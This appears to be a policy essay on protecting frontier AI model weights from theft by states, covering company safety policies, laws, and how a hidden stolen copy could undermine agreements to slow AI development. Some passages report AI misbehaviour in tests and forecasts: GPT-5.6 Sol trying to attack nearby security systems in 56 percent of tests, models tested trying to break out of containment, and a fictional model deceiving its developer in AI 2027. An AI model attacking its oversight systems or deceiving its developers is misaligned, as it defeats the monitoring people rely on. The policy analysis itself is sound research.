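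OpenAI's policy contains the firmest commitment to pause, but the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI would make these judgements itself.

The policies also change often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four times between then and July. Most of those revisions had little to do with security, but anyone relying on a company's promise needs to know which version of the policy contained it.

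### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. This implied that Anthropic would stop training or deploying such models if its security fell behind their capabilities. The February rewrite of the policy removed that language.

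Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the new policy is weaker for future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new one, Anthropic starts with its existing protection and will raise it if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. The policy now mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry.

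Anthropic mainly argues that it can't make the world safe alone. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do frontier research. It also cited RAND's doubts that companies could reach SL5 on their own. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered very costly measures.

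In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, then anything less from the company must be insufficient. He would expect Anthropic to try very hard to meet them, whatever other companies do.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new risk reports that came with them. They are probably right that the old promise was worth less than it seemed. But a promise can be useful even if the company might break it, because breaking it is embarrassing and employees can cite it.

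The remaining promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Under the current policy, Anthropic will delay such a model if either of the following holds and its own protection falls short:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.
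- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

The first condition fails in a close race, and one careless competitor is enough to make the second fail. Anthropic is still free to pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Even the recommendations may not go far enough. For highly capable models, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing one would not significantly help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4, which is meant to protect against a leading state's routine operations. But a model that could replace a whole research staff would surely be a top-priority target.

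Anthropic's timetable is also tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to have made only "a strong majority" of its main security improvements by 1 July 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals before such models arrive, but the models could come first. Anthropic declines to promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, which is reasonable because attackers adapt.

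The roadmap at least lets outsiders follow the company's progress on defenses against state hackers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company wanted to build a small imitation of a research network under extreme security. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to work on other security improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had a prototype and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security of the same standard. The project is still far from an SL5 network, but it should give Anthropic a better idea of how much strict isolation slows research.

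### What OpenAI required before releasing Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model Astra. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Among other things, Astra had built a working attack that let a web page break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer.

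The 2025 framework left the protections for this level to be worked out later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, pointed this out. OpenAI therefore had to decide which protections were good enough while Astra was waiting for release. It aimed to prevent criminals or other attackers from using Astra for serious hacking, and to prevent Astra from attacking systems on its own initiative.

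To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, applied stricter limits to risky accounts and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model, OpenAI added monitors that read its reasoning and can stop a task. It also tested whether Astra would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard problem. Astra never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests.

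OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its internal systems and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It decided on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient and began releasing Astra two days later. These delays show a company can postpone valuable work for safety reasons, at least for a few weeks and after a serious public incident.

OpenAI's stated requirements for Astra do not mention theft of the model's weights or attacks by states. The company may have met private requirements on both. But the published safeguards would do nothing against a state that ran a stolen copy of Astra on its own computers. OpenAI should have made protection from theft a public condition of release for a model this good at hacking.

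Some measures meant to contain AI models probably also make theft harder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models with no live internet access, inside network barriers that cut off the entire cluster. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out. These barriers hinder thieves too, but not those who target the copies that serve customers.

### How outside evaluators marked the policies

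In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. When they wrote the study, they worked for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

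Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. On risk treatment, the part of the assessment that includes security against theft, the median was 21 percent. A company that combined the best existing commitment on each of these criteria would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have improved their scores substantially just by copying competitors.

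Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Companies often promised to develop protections later, or to take an important step "as appropriate" without saying who would decide what was appropriate. That leaves the decision to the company, so nobody can show that it has broken a promise to use appropriate security.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the companies do. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether commitments existed rather than how good they were. A company with excellent secret defences could score badly. Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but that doesn't excuse all the vagueness. A company can announce that it aims to stop routine operations by leading states, and have an independent team test this, without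 revealing where its alarms are.

The marks are also a year old. Anthropic's is probably the most out of date, because the company has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI was preparing another version of its policy in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### What the law requires

According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of it by law. The main laws on frontier model security differ most in their penalties.

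| Law | Attacker | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the company expects | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | The attorney general, while the state's emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
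| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No particular attacker | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with the attorney general bringing cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, then adopts protections that meet the goal. An earlier draft specified RAND's SL3, but the final version does not specify a level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

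The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. A request doesn't mean the Commission suspects a violation, but a company can be fined just for giving a false or incomplete answer. The requests are useful because the Commission can ask for security plans that a company could not safely publish.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework is harder to violate. New York's law, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

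California and the European Code have different rules for reporting stolen weights, and both depend on the company noticing the theft. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that found a foreign service had copied its best model would not have to report it under this rule unless somebody had already been hurt. Under the European Code, the company should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

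The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue, so it matters mainly for the publicity. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, enough to pay for a serious security programme.

Companies often explain how they comply with these laws in a document separate from their main policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the European Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its main policy. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. A company might therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking any in the document that regulators enforce.

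### Whether the law should require resistance to leading states

None of these three laws requires a company to withstand attacks by a leading state. The European Code comes closest, because it requires a company to consider the attackers it expects. Anthropic has written that it may at some point be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers", so the European Commission could reasonably ask why if Anthropic left states out of its security goal.

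Anthropic's reason for weakening its policy is also the best argument for a stricter rule. If no company can protect itself without falling too far behind rivals that don't, a law that binds them all would remove much of the disadvantage. Such a law would also make companies start early on buildings, chips and vetting that take years to prepare. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a post about what making AI safe will involve, argued that companies need at least SL5 once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold. By then, a stolen model could help a state catch up with the company and overtake it.

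Opponents can reply that a legislature can't require something nobody knows how to do. If a law required SL5 tomorrow, companies would have to stop work, move abroad or pretend to comply. Regulators would find the pretence hard to detect because few could imitate a top-priority state operation. California and New York have no intelligence services to warn companies about an attack. A strict law would also slow the companies it covers while foreign developers carried on, although the companies' lead would be worth little if a foreign service could copy their models.

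These objections are strong against a rule requiring SL5 now, but much weaker against one requiring SL4 by a fixed date for models that can do most of an AI researcher's job. RAND thinks SL4 is achievable, and SL4 is aimed at the kind of attack that leading states mount most often. A legislature could specify which attackers companies must be able to stop and let the companies choose the methods, so the law would not go out of date with each new chip.

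Such a rule would need confidential inspections by people who know how states attack, which in practice means help from national security agencies. Companies would also have to report any suspected theft of weights privately to the government, even if no one has been hurt. The reporting duty would cost little and require no new technology, so there is little reason to delay it until the rest is agreed.

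## What a hidden copy would do to an agreement to slow AI development

An agreement to slow AI development can bind only the developers that everyone knows about. A state that had secretly copied the best model before the agreement began would start level with the leaders and could overtake them by making any progress at all.

How far ahead a thief could get depends mainly on its computing power. A thief with few chips would progress slowly, and any thief could gain a much smaller lead during a slowdown than during a full stop. Fear of a hidden copy may harm the agreement as much as a real copy would, since no company can prove that nobody has copied its weights.

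### A pause with an unknown participant

The leading American and Chinese AI companies could agree to stop training more capable models for a year, and inspectors could visit their data centres and find that every company was keeping the agreement. But if an intelligence service had copied one company's best model a few months earlier without the company noticing, the service would have that model on its own machines, without the safeguards, and would not be a party to the agreement.

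If the companies agreed to slow down to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, such as hacking at the level of the best models, the agreement fails from the start because the hidden copy already has that ability. If they wanted time for safety research, the agreement fails more slowly, as the intelligence service holding the copy trains it further or uses it to help build a successor.

Anthropic has warned that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military. China could develop such a model more cheaply by starting from a stolen one. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on relations with China, listed weights, training know-how and chips among the things China may want to steal, both to help its own industry and to weaken American influence. But he also thought China had a different goal from the American companies, which are trying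 to build general AI that can improve itself. If he is right, China might put a stolen model to practical use and make little effort to surpass it.

### What the calls to slow down say about theft

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. The full text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention theft. It comes closest when it says that society may need time to "develop security measures". A short statement with so many signatories will leave things out, but anyone who builds these tools will have to deal with theft.

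*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. It proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants stronger protection against model theft, tighter chip controls, and measures against distillation. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. Security is central to his plan because a single theft could wipe out most of a lead that took years to build.

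In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He set out five principles for legislation, none specifically about theft: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

He also welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House arranged with China in September. A company that discovered a theft might want its government to use the hotline, but neither government is likely to use it to admit to stealing. IFP, an American think tank, comes closer to connecting the two subjects. It recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It also recommends that the government use its talks with China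 to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI.

### How long a rival takes to catch up

The theft matters because it could save a hidden developer many months of catching up. A developer that is *g* months behind when the leaders stop, and then advances at a fraction *s* of their former pace, catches up after *g/s* months. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer four months behind and moving at a quarter of the leaders' former pace would need 4/0.25, or 16, months to catch up.

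The table shows other combinations. The speeds are invented, and real progress won't be this smooth.

| Starting position | One-tenth of the old pace | One-quarter | One-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the leaders' current weights | Level at once | Level at once | Level at once |
| 4 months behind | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 7 months behind | 70 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 9 months behind | 90 months | 36 months | 18 months |

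Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. An interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations puts the current lag at six to eight months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A spy could steal one of these unreleased models, so theft may advance China by more than the published lag.

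During a one-year pause, a developer working at a quarter of the leaders' old pace would make as much progress as the leaders used to make in three months. It would end the year three months ahead of them if it had started with their stolen weights, but still four months behind if it had started seven months behind. A three-month lead could matter a great deal if AI is speeding up its own development.

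By this reckoning, a slowdown is much safer than a stop. If the thief started level with the leaders, but they continued at half their old pace and it moved at a quarter of that pace, the leaders would be ahead after a year by what used to take them three months. The thief could erase that lead by stealing the next model too, and if it kept stealing new models, it would never be behind by much more than the time since its last theft.

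ChinaTalk also looks at a milder policy, in which American companies keep developing models but wait longer to release them. Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might stay the same or grow. That reasoning works for distillation, which needs access to a released model, but not for a spy inside the company. If the company held a model back for six months, a spy could give it to his government six months before any customer could use it.

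### Why chips limit the thief

Training a better model takes a lot of computing power, and so do the experiments that come before it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. A training run that takes three months with the American companies' computing power would take four years with a sixteenth of it. A secret programme would probably have even less, since the Chinese companies need most of their computing power for work the public can see.

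This overstates the disadvantage a little, because a developer can find methods that need less computing. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that 16 times the computing power gives a lead of only about 13 months, since each further step in ability requires several times more computing than the last. Distillation lets a rival close about half of that lead. A pause would leave no new American models to distill, so a rival without stolen weights would probably slow down when the leaders stopped.

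A thief is less dependent on the leaders. Amodei says that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build the next generation of AI. A stolen model could write code, propose experiments and check results for the thief, so the theft would raise *s* as well as reduce *g* to zero. But running the model takes chips. With a sixteenth of the hardware, the thief could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, and those copies would have to share the hardware with the experiments they proposed.

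Stealing a company's methods as well would help an intelligence service more, because with the training code and a few months of internal discussions it would waste less computing power on ideas that don't work.

Chip controls and weight security therefore each partly compensate for weaknesses in the other. If inspectors kept track of nearly all advanced chips, a hidden programme might advance at only a fiftieth of the old pace. After two years, even a thief that started level would be ahead by only about half a month of progress at the old pace. It would still have the stolen model's existing capabilities, which controls on training chips cannot remove.

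### When suspicion is enough

Suspecting a theft can be enough to make a company leave an agreement. In an example with invented numbers, a company might gain 1 from a pause if there is no hidden rival and lose 4 if there is one, because the rival takes the lead. The company should then pause only if it thinks the chance of a hidden rival is below 20 percent. If there is an independent 10 percent chance that each of four companies has had its weights stolen, the chance that at least one has is about 34 percent, so every company could have good reason to reject the pause even if it is fairly confident in its own security.

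This doubt is hard to remove. The lack of any reported theft is weak evidence that intelligence services have not stolen a copy. A company can show an inspector its logs, but skilled intruders may have avoided or altered them.

Suspicion can also lead to secret programmes. A government that thinks a rival has one may start its own as a precaution, and the rival's spies may then find it. A company that wants to leave the agreement for commercial reasons can point to the same danger, and its partners will struggle to tell whether it believes what it says.

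### A race in which knowledge can be dangerous

A simple mathematical model suggests that these problems would not ease even if everyone knew how far along everyone else was. The model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has an ability drawn at random from a range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI works without disaster equals the safety level the winner chose, and a disaster is equally bad for everybody. Enmity measures how much a team minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

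If all the teams know each other's ability, the leader can set its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it went higher, the team in second place would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. When two complete enemies are level, the lead is zero, so both choose no safety and disaster is certain.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger. They also reported that information increases it. Working through their model for two complete enemies, whose abilities vary over a range four times as large as the most that cutting safety can gain, gives these results:

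| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own ability | 0 percent |
| Their own ability only | 8 percent |
| Both teams' abilities | 23 percent |

A team that knows nothing about either side's ability has no reason to think it's in a close race. Once both teams know both abilities, they become reckless when the race is close. But learning more doesn't always make the race more dangerous. If abilities vary only as much as safety does and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 0 percent when teams know neither ability, 56 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both, so learning the rival's ability as well makes the race safer on average.

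The paper assumes that teams either share knowledge or don't. A spy breaks that symmetry, because he learns where the other side stands while it learns nothing about his. If he also steals the weights, he shortens the lead as well. Take two complete enemies again, and a leader that is 0.8 ahead:

- With no theft, the leader chooses safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.
- If a secret theft cuts the real lead to 0.1, the leader still chooses 0.8. The thief can win with safety just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30 percent.
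- If both sides know about the theft, safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

In this example, the secret theft makes the leader lose the race but adds little danger, while its discovery adds a lot. This suggests that detecting thefts is not always good, but the result depends on the model's unrealistic assumption that the teams can respond only by cutting safety. Real governments can also threaten the thief, negotiate, or tighten security before the next theft. The model also treats the race as a single decision and assumes that both sides fear a disaster equally.

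A newer model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute drops some of these assumptions. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, the model allows the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the benefit of winning, and it allows for doubt about whether there is anything to win. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints, which is close to what a hidden thief would do. The column says this outcome ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous AI behaviour with a rival could do more for an agreement than keeping chips from it. But the government receiving the evidence has to believe it, and the one sharing it has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

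### When spies make an agreement safer

Spying can also help sustain an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI. It would first spy on the rival's project, then sabotage it, covertly at first and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter every country from trying to gain such power.

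The argument also applies to a pause. If China had a reliable source inside an American company, it could confirm that the company had stopped, and would have less reason to continue its own development in secret. The United States could learn the same about Chinese companies. During the Cold War, both sides relied on satellites to check each other's missiles, and the arms agreements of 1972 forbade either side to interfere with those satellites.

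Hacking differs from satellite surveillance because a satellite can photograph a missile but can't take it. A hacker with enough access to see which models a company is training may also be able to copy one, and the company can't tell whether he came to look or to copy. Spying also has to work in both directions to reassure both sides. If only one side has good sources, it may feel safe enough to cheat, while the other can't check and suspects the worst. Even evidence of a violation may be of limited use in a dispute, because a government can't present it without exposing its spy.

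Use of a stolen copy is also hard to deter by threatening sabotage. A government can't attack a project it doesn't know exists, and a project that starts with a finished model doesn't need the large first training run that might give it away. Hendrycks and his co-authors want better protection for weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, but that protection would also shut out some of the spies their deterrent depends on.

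### A forecast of theft and its consequences

The best-known attempt to trace the political effects of a theft is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They expected the leading company, which they call OpenBrain, to still be at RAND's SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3 and far from protected against states. Estimates published since then put the real companies' security at a similar or slightly higher level.

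In the story, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027. Its spies have been reading the company's algorithmic secrets for years, but stealing the weights requires a quick operation that is easier to detect. They use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the file in pieces from 25 servers. The servers use confidential computing, but the credentials give the thieves control of the protected machines. An AI system that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer, but too late to stop it.

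The American government then brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that received the model. The attacks do little damage, because China has moved much of its computing into an isolated, well-guarded site. Months later, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is deceiving it. Some people want to slow down, but others point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

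The story shows how a theft can affect a decision to slow down long after the event, by removing the lead that would have made slowing down feasible. The Americans in the story know what they lost. Had the theft stayed hidden, they would have thought their lead was much longer, and slowing down would have seemed safer than it was. The details are guesses, and the story follows one path among many, so it isn't evidence that such a theft will happen.

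### Letting inspectors in without letting secrets out

An agreement needs inspection, and inspection lets more people near the secrets. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators have already run into this problem. Six employees of the non-profit METR have had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

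Under the arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can demand that METR remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Before this, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the access still falls short of what the companies promised. He may be right, but a company worried about foreign spies has good reason to keep its most valuable details from visitors, and would have a far stronger reason if those visitors were officials of a rival state.

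*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to check on a rival that doesn't want to reveal its secrets. It recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, because these are hard to find and a developer can split a training run among many sites. The supply of advanced chips is easier to monitor because few companies make them.

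| Method | What the inspector learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips and install cameras | How many chips are in a building, and whether any leave | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Make chips report where they are | A chip's rough location, from how fast it answers distant servers | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the location |
| Repeat some of the declared work elsewhere | Whether the site's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets |
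| Restrict the connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily combine for a large training run | Still lets each group run a finished model |
| Fit a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing what its owner declared | Nobody has built one ready for this use |

Inspectors can combine several of these methods to account for how a site's chips are used. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If a forbidden training run would need 20 million, the owner has to account for more than 67.6 million, or about 77 percent, to show that too few remain for the run. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites, since a cheater could split the run among them.

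Restricting chips' connections looks especially useful. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link is fast enough to carry a model's answers, but not the gradients that chips exchange during training. This restriction requires no access to the owner's code. It would also slow a thief trying to copy the weights out, so the same equipment could serve both the inspectors and the company's security team.

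Inspectors could use confidential computing to test a rival's model without seeing its weights. Both sides would approve a testing program, and the hardware would run only that program and release only the results. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state, and the attacks of autumn 2025 have since justified their doubt. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new hardware and can cover nearly any kind of violation.

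Most technical verification methods need years of development. But Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even if they had to start soon, because inspectors inside data centres could do by hand much of what the technology would do. Allowing those inspections would take a great deal of political will. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check. The New Indian Express has the same doubt about his proposed speed limit, since a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. It cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance.

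Even good inspection would probably miss a stolen copy that nobody was training. A model of a few terabytes fits on disks in a drawer, and counting chips won't reveal it. When the thief runs the model, it may look to inspectors like any other finished model answering questions. They could compare it with fingerprints of the leading companies' models, but a little further training changes the fingerprint. A watermark in the weights might last longer, if the inspectors had enough access to look for it. Inspection is therefore much better at limiting how fast a thief improves a stolen model than at showing whether the thief has one.

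### Making an agreement that can survive a theft

Negotiators could reduce the damage by assuming that somebody may already have a copy. They could agree to a slowdown instead of a full stop, or keep each pause short and renew it after a review. During a three-month pause, a thief working at a quarter of the earlier pace would gain less than a month's worth of progress at that earlier pace. The parties could also agree in advance what to do if one of them discovers a theft, so that this doesn't set off the reckless race in Armstrong's model. For example, they might report the theft to one another through a channel like the new hotline and count the thief's chips before anyone resumes training.

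A pause also makes the weights a more attractive target. In a race, a stolen model is out of date within months. If the leaders stop for two years, their last model remains the best one known to exist, and thieves have the whole two years to steal it. A company should therefore finish securing its weights before a pause begins, and delete every copy it doesn't need.

An agreement to slow AI development would at least make it easier for a company to put its best model behind an air gap, because the company loses much less by doing so if its rivals have also stopped development.
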